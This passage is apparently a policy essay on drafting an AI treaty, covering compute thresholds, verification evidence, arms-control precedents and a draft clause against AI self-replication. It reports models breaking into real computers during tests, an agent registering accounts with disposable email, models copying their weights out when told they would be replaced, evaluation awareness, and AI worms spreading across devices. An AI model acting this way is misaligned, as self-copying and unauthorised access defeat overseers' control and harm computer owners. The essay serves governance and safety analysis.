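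The threefold figure comes from a 2024 study of 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that the study found the computing needed for a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months, with a confidence interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. This is a 2.7-fold improvement a year, with a range of about twofold to sixfold. The study covered only pretraining, the first stage of training and at the time by far the largest. Much of the recent progress has come from later stages.

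Newer estimates are higher. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) used models from 2023 to 2025. For each level on an index of AI ability, it identified the models that reached that level with less training than any before them, and measured how quickly the requirement fell. The median across the levels was 16-fold a year, and an average weighted towards the levels the author trusted most was 60-fold. These estimates measure the decline in the training needed to match an ability that another developer has already reached, which is what matters for a limit meant to keep an ability out of reach.

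Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published in February 2026, gives a best guess of tenfold improvement a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. Its author, Anson Ho, who also worked on the 2024 study, says the evidence is poor. Developers often do not publish how much computing they used, so a trend line may be based on only a handful of models, and one such line implied a 30,000-fold improvement in a year. Another researcher has argued that even the 2024 estimate could be up to nine times too high.

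| Fall per year | 10^25 today matches, after one year | After two years | Time before a hundredfold safety margin is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold (2012–2023, pretraining) | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 4.2 years |
| 10-fold (best guess, 2026) | 10^24 | 10^23 | 2 years |
| 16-fold (median, 2023–2025) | 6.3 × 10^23 | 3.9 × 10^22 | 1.7 years |
| 60-fold (weighted average, 2023–2025) | 1.7 × 10^23 | 2.8 × 10^21 | 1.1 years |

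Tenfold seems a sensible figure for a drafter to plan on, because it lies within both recent ranges and a limit that proves too strict is easier to correct than one that proves too loose.

A treaty that caps training compute might itself slow the decay of its threshold. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) traces most of the measured efficiency gains between 2017 and 2023 to two changes of method that help more in larger training runs. In its experiments, the newer type of network was 6.3 times as efficient as an older one at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If efficiency has improved mainly because developers kept scaling up, a cap on scale would slow efficiency gains too. Ho takes this seriously but points out that the experiments stopped at 10^18 operations, and the paper extrapolates from there to 10^23. The experiments also left out better data,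 which he thinks explains more of the recent gains. Drafters should therefore not rely on a cap to slow efficiency gains.

A single computing limit also lets some developers build more capable models than others. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) found that developers differ by up to 61-fold in the computing they need to reach the same ability. If the least efficient needs 10^25 operations, the most efficient needs about 1.6 × 10^23, well below the threshold for the MIRI draft's ban.

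Training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so a developer that follows the trend would pass a limit set at ten times its last model's compute in about 17 months. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that tens of models would soon pass the EU's threshold, which dates from 2023. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it, but the Commission had not committed to doing so.

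### What a limit on training misses

In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one. Ho's example is DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97 per cent of the larger model's ability for about 3 per cent of the computing. If a company trains a model with 10^25 operations and another group distils it at the same ratio, the copy needs about 3 × 10^23 operations. That is below both the EU's threshold and the level at which the MIRI draft bans training, though the draft would still require approval.

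Training thresholds do not count the computing done when a model is used. A model can try a problem hundreds of times and keep the best answer, or reason at much greater length before it replies. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) illustrates the effect with an ability that takes 10^26 training operations in a model that answers immediately but only 10^24 in one that works longer on each answer. None of the thresholds that Ansari reviewed in European, American and British policy counts this computing. Neither does the MIRI draft, whose definition of training covers only methods that change a model's weights. Barnett responds that dangerous amounts of such computing may need large clusters, which inspectors would be watching anyway, but this holds only while the amounts stay large.

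Small specialised models can be dangerous even when they use far less computing than any threshold. A drug-discovery tool generated 40,000 toxic molecules in 2022, and the traffic model in the militia's drone needs a tiny fraction of the computing that a chatbot does. Any threshold high enough to exempt ordinary business software would also exempt both. Drafters have to ban the dangerous uses directly, as the Chemical Weapons Convention already does for a weapons programme that uses drug-discovery software.

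A threshold can also cover harmless models, since a very large model that only steers cars or reads medical scans may exceed 10^24 operations. The MIRI draft therefore lets its technical body grant exemptions for self-driving vehicles, medical technology and safety tests. Each exemption requires a judgement about purpose or capability, so the difficulties the threshold was meant to avoid return, though for far fewer models.

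### Lower limits, regular revision and triggers

Defenders of thresholds accept most of this, and some propose setting the limit well below the level at which danger begins. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, found that the proposals generally favour lower thresholds than existing laws do. If danger begins at 10^26 operations today, a limit of 10^24 leaves a hundredfold margin, which lasts about four years at the old rate of decay and two years at a tenfold yearly rate. In the meantime, the ban also covers many harmless models.

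Other proposals would revise the threshold regularly. Miotti and Wasil proposed that the parties meet in Geneva at least once a year to do this. If the right limit falls tenfold each year, a limit set at one annual meeting will be ten times too high by the next. The MIRI draft would let the head of its technical body change a threshold immediately if waiting posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it. The council would at first consist of the United States and China, each with a veto. For comparison, the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention first changed their lists of chemicals 22 years after it entered into force.

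Whether a threshold should be raised or lowered over time depends on its purpose. The European Commission is presumably under pressure to raise its threshold, because it was meant to single out the few leading models and now catches dozens. A treaty meant to keep a fixed ability out of reach, such as competent help with nerve agents, would have to lower its threshold every year, so drafters who want to do both need two thresholds.

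The treaty can't keep lowering its training limit for long. If the limit starts at 10^24 operations and falls tenfold a year, it reaches 10^22 after two years, which 16 chips can perform in a week. After three years the same chips could reach the limit in under a day, and the treaty would be regulating equipment that an ordinary office might own. For this reason, the MIRI researchers would also restrict research that makes training more efficient, though they concede that banning research is "normally a bad idea". The Wassenaar controls on technical information threatened to hamper people who only wanted to report software flaws. Research on efficient training is at least as hard to separate from ordinary computer science, since a method that lets developers train a dangerous model with less computation does the same for a translation program.

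The most persuasive reply is to use the threshold to decide which models deserve a closer look. *International Agreements on AI Safety* cites the description of thresholds as an "initial filter", and Ansari thinks they are useful for screening but insufficient alone. Misclassifying a model then does much less harm. A harmless large model gets some extra paperwork, and the regulator can still act against a dangerous small one if the law lets officials designate it individually, as in the EU. The MIRI draft itself takes this approach between 10^22 and 10^24 operations, where inspectors see the code and data before training and the technical body can order a pause if the model shows worrying abilities.

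A trigger of this kind is probably enough for hacking or help with weapons, provided that the scrutiny happens before release. It is weaker against superintelligence as MIRI understands it, because a model that is dangerous to its own developers may cause harm before anyone has finished examining it. Someone who shares that fear has good reason to want an outright cap on training. But by recent estimates, even a hundredfold safety margin lasts only one to two years, and keeping a cap effective for longer requires policing what researchers are allowed to find out.

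## What evidence could show a breach

A government that accuses another of breaking a treaty needs evidence of something the treaty bans. The nerve agent in the Salisbury victims' blood was enough to show a breach of the Chemical Weapons Convention, but it would not have shown one if the convention had banned only large stockpiles. The drafters of an AI treaty have to ask who could collect the evidence needed under each possible wording, and most of that evidence is on computers that belong to the accused government.

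### Telling uses apart and letting inspectors in

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) rates 24 weapons technologies on two scales to explain why states have managed to limit some but not others.

Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use. It is high for warships, which have guns and armour that freighters lack, and low for uranium enrichment, since the same plant can supply power stations or bombs. It is also lower when factories make both versions with the same equipment, or when an owner can quickly convert one into the other. Integration is how widely armies and the civilian economy use a technology, and it determines how much an inspection reveals. Someone who inspects a drone factory for armed drones also learns how the company builds its commercial ones.

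States need more inspection when a technology's uses are hard to tell apart, but they can tolerate less when the technology is widespread. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination a "dead zone", and anti-satellite weapons fell into it in the 1970s. The Soviet Union wanted a ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, since a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. The Americans refused, but they struggled to find a way for the Soviets to check that the shuttle was harmless. Three rounds of talks failed, and by 1984 the Reagan administration had concluded that inspections could create "an unacceptable risk" by revealing information about other systems.

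| Technology | Can outsiders tell military from civilian use? | Use in armies | Use in the economy | What states agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons | hardly | narrow | wide | a ban with intrusive inspections |
| Biological weapons since 1953 | hardly | narrow | wide | a ban without inspections |
| Conventional explosives | easily | wide | wide | limits that each state checks with its own intelligence |
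| Cyber weapons | hardly | wide | wide | nothing |

Vaynman and Volpe did not rate mines separately. A finished anti-personnel mine is easier to recognise as a weapon than explosives in general, because it has no civilian use. It also has few military uses, so on these scales mines should be among the easiest weapons to control. But the scales do not measure how easily an owner can hide a weapon, and a crate of mines fits in a shed. The Mine Ban Treaty has no standing inspectorate. Its members report their stocks every year, and Landmine Monitor's researchers compare the reports with what they find.

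Vaynman and Volpe rate chemical and biological weapons identically, yet only the chemical treaty has inspectors. They keep chemical weapons out of the dead zone because armies used them so narrowly, but that is equally true of biological weapons. Their framework is therefore better at explaining why inspection is difficult than at predicting whether states will accept it. In the chemical talks, companies pressed for limits on inspections to protect their trade secrets, and governments agreed on a regime that industry could accept.

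Vaynman and Volpe did not rate AI either, but they expected its military uses to be hard to distinguish from civilian ones and widely integrated with them, and concluded that efforts to control it would face insurmountable challenges. That seems right for a file of model weights, but less clearly so for the data centre where a developer trains the model, which satellites can see. Similarly, an American official said in 1967 that outsiders could often find nuclear plants but could rarely tell what went on inside without inspection. States let nuclear inspectors in partly because a reactor reveals little about the rest of an army. A data centre may hold the records of a bank, a hospital and a ministry, so its owner has far more to lose from an inspection.

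### A weapon defined by its tests

Cold War negotiators based a capability test on evidence that the other side could collect for itself. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union restricted defences against long-range nuclear missiles, but not defences against aircraft or shorter-range missiles. Since a good anti-aircraft missile might also hit a nuclear warhead, Article II counted an interceptor as an ABM interceptor if a state had built and deployed it for that role or if it was "of a type tested in an ABM mode". Article VI banned both sides from testing other systems in that mode.

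Presumably no general would rely on an interceptor that had never hit a realistic target, and test flights are hard to hide from radar. But the treaty did not define "in an ABM mode". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements* (2000), the United States issued its own definition at the signing. An interceptor would count as tested in that mode if it was fired at a target that flew like a long-range missile, was tested alongside an ABM interceptor or radar at the same test range, or flew too high for shooting down aircraft. The two governments agreed on criteria in 1978 but kept them secret. *A History of the ABM Treaty in Russia* (2000) recounts repeated American complaints about Soviet compliance in the treaty's first fifteen years, most of them about "gray" areas.

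In the 1990s the ambiguity became a problem for the United States, which wanted better defences against short-range missiles like the Scuds Iraq had fired at Israel and Saudi Arabia in 1991. The shortest-range missile that the two sides had treated as strategic in 1972 was a Soviet submarine missile with a range of 1,400 kilometres. By then China had a regional missile with a range of 3,500 kilometres. Under the old standard, a defence tested against a target like the Chinese missile might count as an ABM system.

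The United States proposed to count an interceptor only if it had *demonstrated* that it could destroy a target moving faster than 5 kilometres a second. The Chinese missile reached about that speed, and modern long-range missiles reached at least 7. Russia objected that a system might be able to stop its missiles without having been tested against them. Russia wanted to limit the interceptor's own speed to 3 kilometres a second, and to limit the number and location of the defences. The Americans refused because the Navy was considering interceptors that flew at more than 4.

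In a 1997 compromise, the Standing Consultative Commission's *First Agreed Statement* automatically exempted a system from the ABM limits if, in its tests, the interceptor never exceeded 3 kilometres a second and the target never exceeded 5 kilometres a second or a range of 3,500 kilometres. A second statement applied the same target limits to systems with faster interceptors and banned interceptors in space, but left each government to judge whether its own faster systems otherwise complied.

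Under the 1997 agreed statements on the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, an interceptor that flies at 2.8 kilometres a second would have been cleared automatically if the Army tested it against a target that flies at 4.5 kilometres a second and has a range of 3,000 kilometres. It would have lost that clearance if the Army tested it against a target that flies at 6. An interceptor that flies at 4.5 could also have been tested against the slower target, but its owner would still have had to apply the secret 1978 criteria. The statements never took effect, and the United States left the treaty in 2002.

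The figures suited verification because a rival can measure speed and range from a distance. The rules also counted a missile as an interceptor in all its launches if a state had tested it "even once" against a ballistic target. Russia's objection was still sound, because a test record shows only the least that a system can do.

Copying this rule for AI would discourage developers from testing for danger. AISI told Claude Mythos Preview to attack networks to find out how dangerous the model was. If a treaty banned any model "of a type tested" in attacking networks, those trials would have made it a banned weapon, while a developer that never ran such tests would have stayed within the law. Untested models are also more worrying than untested interceptors, because a model can become good at hacking through ordinary programming work. Drafters should therefore require tests and attach consequences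 to the results, so that a developer gains nothing by avoiding testing.

### What ten thousand clean runs prove

Evaluations are the closest AI equivalent of a test flight. For example, if a treaty banned systems that attack networks in response to ordinary requests, testers might give a system 10,000 ordinary requests and see no attack.

If the system fails with probability *p* on each independent run, the chance of *n* clean runs in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For 95 per cent confidence, testers find the failure rate at which a clean record would have only a 5 per cent chance, by solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05. For large *n*, *p* is very close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

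After 10,000 runs without a failure, the true failure rate could therefore still be as high as 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a system that received 100 million requests a day would fail 30,000 times. To bring the limit down to one failure in a million, the testers would need three million runs without a failure. If each run took an hour, this would take a thousand computers 125 days.

Even this is optimistic, because test runs are seldom independent. If the testers wrote 100 different requests and repeated each one 100 times, and if failures depend mainly on the request, they have effectively made only about 100 trials. The limit is then 3 per cent, or 30,000 in a million. The calculation also assumes that the test requests resemble real ones, so the limit does not apply to a user who searches for the one wording that works.

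The result also depends on which runs the testers count. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which the company's models had broken into real computers during hacking tests. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it thought a model could have reached the internet, and found three break-ins. It later found a fourth, then searched about 481 million transcripts of all kinds and found no more cases as serious. Three in 141,000 is about 21 per million, and four in 481 million is less than one in 100 million. A company that wanted to look safe would quote the lower rate, but neither is the chance that a model with internet access will break into something, because the first search missed some relevant transcripts and the second included millions of runs in which no break-in was possible.

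A treaty could still use this arithmetic for a rule about ordinary requests. It could allow a failure rate of, say, one in 10,000 and require 30,000 runs without a failure on requests that inspectors choose.

Clean runs are much weaker evidence in a capability test, because the testers may have used poor instructions or tools. METR (2026), a research group that tests AI models, tried Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of the group's hardest software tasks before the model's release in June. The group had hoped to estimate an upper limit on the model's abilities, but the tasks were not hard enough, so it relied partly on past trends and on information from Anthropic. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

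### Models that recognise a test

In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and run more cleanly during it. An AI model may also recognise a test and behave differently during it, even if nobody programmed it to.

Anthropic looks for signs that a model knows it is being tested by examining its internal workings during the test. A second AI model then scores how strongly any such awareness is connected to what the model does. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43 per cent of the transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, the score was high enough to link that awareness to a concrete choice. The figures for three earlier models were between 32 and 36 per cent. The essay criticises Anthropic for offering little or no estimate of how far this awareness changes the model's behaviour,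 or in which direction. Without one, nobody can say how much weight to give a clean result. Running more tests would not help, because the 3/*n* calculation assumes that the system behaves in use as it does in tests.

METR recently assessed evidence of this kind. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning models acting on aims their developer did not want, was improbable. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was low, but only as a best guess based mainly on the models' limited abilities and much less on the company's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident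 that the report's methods would detect a higher risk. They described their review as "relatively lightweight", and Anthropic could have vetoed it, though the company redacted nothing.

Reviewers with more access also disagreed with the company. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted in November that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic had written the threshold and shown METR extensive private data. A treaty that attached a duty to crossing such a threshold would also have to specify whose reading of the evidence prevails.

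### Records, logs and people

Evaluations mainly support capability tests. Other evidence suits other definitions.

| Evidence | Tests it suits best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Chip records and data-centre inspections | threshold | small or scattered training runs |
| Training data, code and instructions to staff | design, purpose | the developer holds them and can edit them |
| Evaluations | capability | a clean result proves little |
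| Logs of use | conduct, sometimes purpose | people running private copies need not keep any |
| Incident reports and traces on a victim's network | conduct | they come after the harm |
| Whistleblowers and defectors | purpose, design | they are rare and hard to corroborate |

Counting chips is not enough to enforce a limit on training. The MIRI draft sets the limit at 10^24 operations, which 10,000 H100 chips running at half speed could do in a little over two days. An inspector who visits once a year could miss the whole run, so inspectors would need a continuous record that the data centre's owner cannot alter. The 2025 report *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes six largely independent ways to check compliance, including security features inside the chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and measures that rely on people, such as whistleblower programmes.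 Much of the hardware still has to be built or tested against determined attempts to cheat.

Monitoring devices could help inspectors detect breaches while exposing less confidential information. A sealed counter that reports only how many operations a group of chips has done reveals nothing about a bank's records on the same machines. The count would not show whether the chips were training a model or answering customers, but inspectors might be able to tell from the traffic between chips, which is usually much heavier in large training runs.

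Developers could also spread a training run over many small sites. At half speed, 16 chips would need about four years to perform 10^24 operations. A hundred such groups would need about two weeks if they lost no time exchanging results over the internet. They would lose some, and the 2026 paper *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* addresses how much. The answer determines how small a group of chips treaty inspectors have to worry about.

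Logs are useful evidence for rules about conduct because they record what a system did. The four break-ins that Anthropic found happened because an outside partner had mistakenly connected the tests to the internet, while the models had been told they were in a simulation. Nobody at the company had intended an attack, so a ban based on purpose would not have covered the break-ins, but a rule against entering networks without the owner's permission would have. Anthropic found them because it had kept the transcripts and chose to search them. It found the fourth, from January, only in August, when staff were collecting transcripts to share with METR. A treaty could require companies to keep logs and report incidents within days, but it would still depend on companies to search the logs.

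Evidence of purpose and design lies largely in what people said to each other, so insiders are the best witnesses. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the head of a laboratory in Leningrad, defected to Britain and described a secret Soviet biological weapons programme. Building a leading AI model takes a large staff, many of whom would know if the company had rewarded the model in training for breaking into computer systems. But fine-tuning an existing model for the same purpose takes only a few people, and a government can choose them for their loyalty, which makes them less likely to reveal a breach.

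Some developers have begun to let outsiders work among their staff. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving evaluators such as METR continuing access like that of employees, and asked other companies to do the same. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and too many social ties to AI companies, and Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. The last objection is the most serious for a treaty, because inspectors are not independent if the company they inspect can dismiss them.

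Access also does not guarantee that the evidence can be made public. Anthropic showed METR a great deal for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster. This resembles the problem Vaynman and Volpe describe. An American company withheld this evidence from the public after showing it to an American evaluator, so the United States is unlikely to show such evidence to Chinese inspectors.

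### How the chemical inspectors work

Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have to declare their weapons, their weapons plants and many of their ordinary chemical plants. OPCW inspectors visit the declared sites to check that the declarations are accurate and that the types and quantities of chemicals fit the stated purpose. By July 2023 they had confirmed the destruction of every declared stockpile, about 72,000 tonnes.

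A country's declaration of its chemical weapons can be incomplete. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, and other countries removed and destroyed the roughly 1,300 tonnes of chemicals it declared. In April 2017 sarin killed more than 80 people in Khan Shaykhun, Syria, and a joint investigation by the UN and the OPCW blamed the government. The use of sarin proved the breach, although inspectors had not found a hidden stock.

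The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member that suspects an undeclared site demand a challenge inspection anywhere on another member's territory. The accused state has no right to refuse, and only a three-quarters majority of the OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection, within 12 hours. No member has ever asked for one. After the Salisbury poisoning, Britain invited OPCW experts to confirm what the poison was, but did not demand an inspection in Russia. A government that asks may have to reveal how its spies learned of the site, and it will look foolish if the inspectors find nothing. The right to demand an inspection may still deter some cheating, though nobody can measure how much.

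An AI treaty could copy the convention's declarations fairly easily, with data centres and large training runs in place of plants and stocks. Challenge inspections would work badly for AI. The host can keep inspectors waiting for up to 108 hours after they enter the country. That delay matters less for chemicals because they leave residues. In 1992 investigators took soil from craters in Birjinni, a Kurdish village that Iraqi aircraft had bombed four years earlier, and a British laboratory found traces of sarin's breakdown products in it. But a technician can copy a model to a portable drive and wipe the original in an afternoon. The convention also lets the host protect its secrets by covering equipment and logging off computers, which an AI inspector would need to examine.

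AI treaty inspectors would do better with evidence collected before anyone suspects a breach, such as sealed chip records and copies of logs held by a third party. The host could still refuse to open them, but the refusal would itself be evidence, and a treaty could class it as a breach.

### Is an unverifiable ban worthless?

A sceptic could argue against having a ban at all. If nobody can detect cheating, honest governments give up the weapon while dishonest ones keep it, which leaves the honest ones worse off than they would be without a treaty.

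The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is a strong example for those who doubt that a breach can be shown. It has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union, one of its sponsors, went on to build a vast secret biological weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. A team led by Matthew Meselson could not begin to map where the victims had been until 1992, the year President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme. The team found that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

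Yet the ban had some value even while one of its main parties was breaking it. The United States had already renounced biological weapons in 1969 and lost little by staying in the treaty, since it had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Because the treaty banned the programme, Pasechnik's account was evidence of a breach, not just intelligence about a rival's arsenal, so Britain and the United States could press Moscow to stop. Today no government openly claims a right to biological weapons, so any state that wants them has to hide its laboratories, mislead its allies and trust its scientists to keep quiet.

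Rules about use need less verification, because victims notice violations. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 covered only the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, which Vaynman and Volpe describe as the most observable part of the problem. For AI, they similarly recommend limiting behaviour where states cannot check capabilities. They accept that governments can then respond only after the damage. For break-ins at hospitals that may be tolerable, because a hospital can recover and its government can retaliate or impose sanctions.

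The value of an unverifiable ban thus depends on what a cheat would gain before being caught. For a model that specialises in improving nerve agents, the gain is probably small, since states that want such weapons can already make them, and the biological treaty is a fair precedent. A general model that attacks networks is useful every day, so states would be much more tempted to keep one, and a ban on possession without any checks would mostly restrain honest states. The Soviet biological weapons programme stayed largely hidden for more than fifteen years. If MIRI is right about superintelligence, one successful secret breach would defeat a ban on developing it, so the ban's supporters cannot rely on the biological precedent and need verification that works before training ends.

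## A draft clause tried on hard cases

A computer worm copies itself from one machine to the next without human help. An AI system could do the same by breaking into a computer and installing a working copy of itself, which would then repeat the process. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) demonstrated the break-in and the copying together. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (2026), Zhou and Freeman think small models may be months away from spreading across cheap household devices such as smart ovens and TV boxes, where nobody could switch off all the copies from one place.

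The older evidence is weaker. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) rated the evidence for autonomous replication "Speculative" because the two studies it assessed, which covered systems up to mid-2025, pointed in opposite directions. The rating describes the quality of the evidence, not the level of risk.

Few people would defend this behaviour, but a ban on it needs careful wording because ordinary cloud software does nearly the same thing with permission.

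### Five clauses and six cases

Each clause below bans the behaviour by a different test. For simplicity, all five bind everybody, although a treaty binds only states.

| Test | Sample clause |
|---|---|
| Purpose | No one may make or keep an AI system for the purpose of having it copy itself to computers without their owners' permission and run there. |
| Design | No one may make or keep an AI system designed or adapted to copy itself to computers without their owners' permission and run there. |
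| Capability | No one may make or keep an AI system capable of copying itself to computers without their owners' permission and running there. |
| Conduct | No one may run an AI system that copies itself to a computer without its owner's permission and keeps running there. |
| Threshold | No one may run an AI system that starts copies of itself on more than 50 computers in 24 hours. |

The threshold counts new copies instead of training compute because small models would be harder to stop. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, explains that the largest models have to run in data centres, where their developers can shut them down. By contrast, Anthropic's researchers got a small model to run, slowly, on 15 TV boxes that cost about $55 each.

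In the first of the six cases, a company's customer-service agent starts extra copies of itself on rented servers when the queue grows, as the rental contract allows. In the second, a general model could copy itself to strangers' computers if somebody gave it the right tools, but nobody has. In the third, a government laboratory releases a self-copying system on its own sealed network of eight computers. In the fourth, an intelligence agency releases such a system into another country's household devices. In the fifth, a stranger downloads a published model, trains it to break into devices and copy itself, and releases it. In the sixth, a company's agent has a long calculation to finish on a server that is about to shut down. It finds a supplier's password in an old email, copies itself to the supplier's machine and works there for nine days.

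| Case | Sensible result | Purpose | Design | Capability | Conduct | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud service with permission | allow | allows | allows | bans, wrongly | allows | bans, wrongly |
| General model that never has | allow | allows | allows | bans, wrongly | allows | allows |
| Sealed laboratory | allow | allows | bans, wrongly | bans, wrongly | allows | allows, for now |
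| Release by a state | ban | bans | bans | bans | bans | bans, weeks late |
| Open weights altered by a stranger | ban the altered copy only | bans | bans | bans the original too | bans | bans, weeks late |
| Single accident | require report and clean-up | misses | misses | bans the system | bans, as if deliberate | misses |

The capability clause bans the cloud service because the command that starts a copy on a rented server also works with a stolen password. The definition of autonomous replication in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) would not fix this, because it covers the ability to make copies, spread across computing infrastructure and adapt to obstacles without human help, and does not mention permission.

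Whether the clause bans the general model depends on how testers set up the test. Anthropic planted an AI worm in a simulated network of eight devices, and only one of the open models it tried, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, completed every step. It reached all eight devices in four of five trials. Gregory Kurtzer, the head of the software company CIQ, objected that the researchers' own software had launched the programs, that the researchers had told the programs to spread, and that the target machines required no password. The clause would ban GLM-5.2 if testers left the machines open, but might not if they locked them. Zhou and Freeman call their own tests simplified, and they expect small models to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026. The clause would then cover models that people run on their own computers.

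Negotiators could read "capable" narrowly and count only the tools already connected to a model, so the ban would not cover the general model. But then the ban would apply only once somebody connects the tools, perhaps minutes before the release.

The design clause bans the laboratory's system because the staff built it to spread, whatever their reasons. The purpose clause allows the system because of those reasons, but it also allows the accident, since nobody wanted the agent to move. Such accidents are plausible. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* reports a 2024 finding that leading models sometimes tried to copy their weights to outside servers when told they would be replaced.

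The threshold clause is the worst of the five. It bans a busy cloud service, and it allows the laboratory only because the laboratory uses just eight computers. It would also be slow to catch a real release. Zhou and Freeman expect the number of copies to double over days. If it doubles every three days from a single copy, the system first starts more than 50 copies in one day on about day 24, when some 250 are already running. An agency that wanted its system only in 20 chosen ministries would never cross the limit.

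The conduct clause gives a sensible result in five of the six cases and is too harsh in the accident case. But it applies only after the system has taken over its first computer, which is late for a system that cannot be switched off.

### A combined clause

The draft clause below is meant to keep the conduct rule while making up for its lateness. It is an illustration, not a recommendation, and its figures are placeholders.

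1. No state shall use an AI system to copy itself to a computer without the owner's permission and run there, prepare a system for that use, or help anyone in any way to do either.
2. Permission must cover the copying itself. Permission gained by deception does not count, and a government cannot give permission for a computer it does not own. A system copies itself if it starts another working copy, wherever that copy gets its weights, or installs a different AI system that goes on copying.
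3. Each state shall take reasonable legal and practical measures to prevent people under its jurisdiction from doing what paragraph 1 forbids, and to prevent the AI systems they run from copying themselves in this way by accident. If it happens anyway, the state shall report it within 72 hours of learning of it and help to remove the copies, whoever was at fault.
4. A laboratory may build and test such systems in order to protect against them if its government has declared the work, it uses no more than 50 computers, and it shows before and during each test that its network cannot reach any other.
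5. An annex lists indicators that a system is copying itself without permission. The parties may change the annex by a two-thirds vote. Copying that matches no indicator is still a breach.

Paragraph 1 follows the GGE's December 2025 text in forbidding a particular use of a wide class of systems. The ban on preparing comes from Article I of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which forbids military preparations to use chemical weapons. The words "in any way" come from the rule on assistance in both that convention and the Mine Ban Treaty. Without the ban on preparing, a state could store a finished replicator until it wanted to use it. The ban also means that the treaty needs an exception for research, because a laboratory's test system looks exactly like preparation.

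The idea of permission comes from the words "without right" in the Budapest Convention. The sentence on deception is new, and one AI agent's conduct suggests why it is needed. During one of the Anthropic tests that led to break-ins, Claude Mythos 5 looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number and then, Anthropic reported, registered an account with a disposable email address. A system that rented a server under a false name would have the server company's permission in form only.

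The sentence on weights is there because, in Zhou and Freeman's account, a worm could either carry its weights along or download them again from a public site. The words "transfer its weights" alone would not cover the download.

Paragraph 3 takes its duty to prevent from Article 9 of the Mine Ban Treaty, which the GGE's December text also resembled. Its duty to report is closer to the 1986 convention on early notification of nuclear accidents, which governments agreed within months of the Chernobyl disaster.

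The research exception combines the Chemical Weapons Convention's numerical limits on nerve agents held for protective work with the Budapest Convention's exemption for authorised testing. A state needs only one copy, so limiting scale would be a poor check on its own, and the paragraph relies more on containment. Before a test, an outsider could put a simple program on the network that only tries to contact a server elsewhere. If the message arrives, the test doesn't start. This check would probably have caught the mistaken internet connection in all four of those Anthropic tests. Each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of work, so the program should keep trying throughout.

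UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* calls early detection of replication abilities essential because the harm may be especially difficult to reverse. A laboratory that could not test for these abilities would detect little. The tests can still be useful on a sealed network, because staff can simulate outside services and let a model try to rent a simulated server.

The annex is modelled on the schedules of the Chemical Weapons Convention, and like them it does not set the limits of the ban, since a poison that no schedule lists can still be a weapon. Possible indicators include new copies of a model on machines the operator had not listed in advance, weights arriving on a computer that was never meant to run AI, and copies leaving notes for later copies. Anthropic found that such notes raised small models' success at one set-up task from 45 per cent in the first generation to as much as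 84 per cent in later ones. The annex has to be easy to change because the hardware changes. An inspector in early 2026 might have watched only data-centre chips, but by October a small model had run AI on eight of the nine types of cheap device in Zhou and Freeman's tests.

### The six cases again

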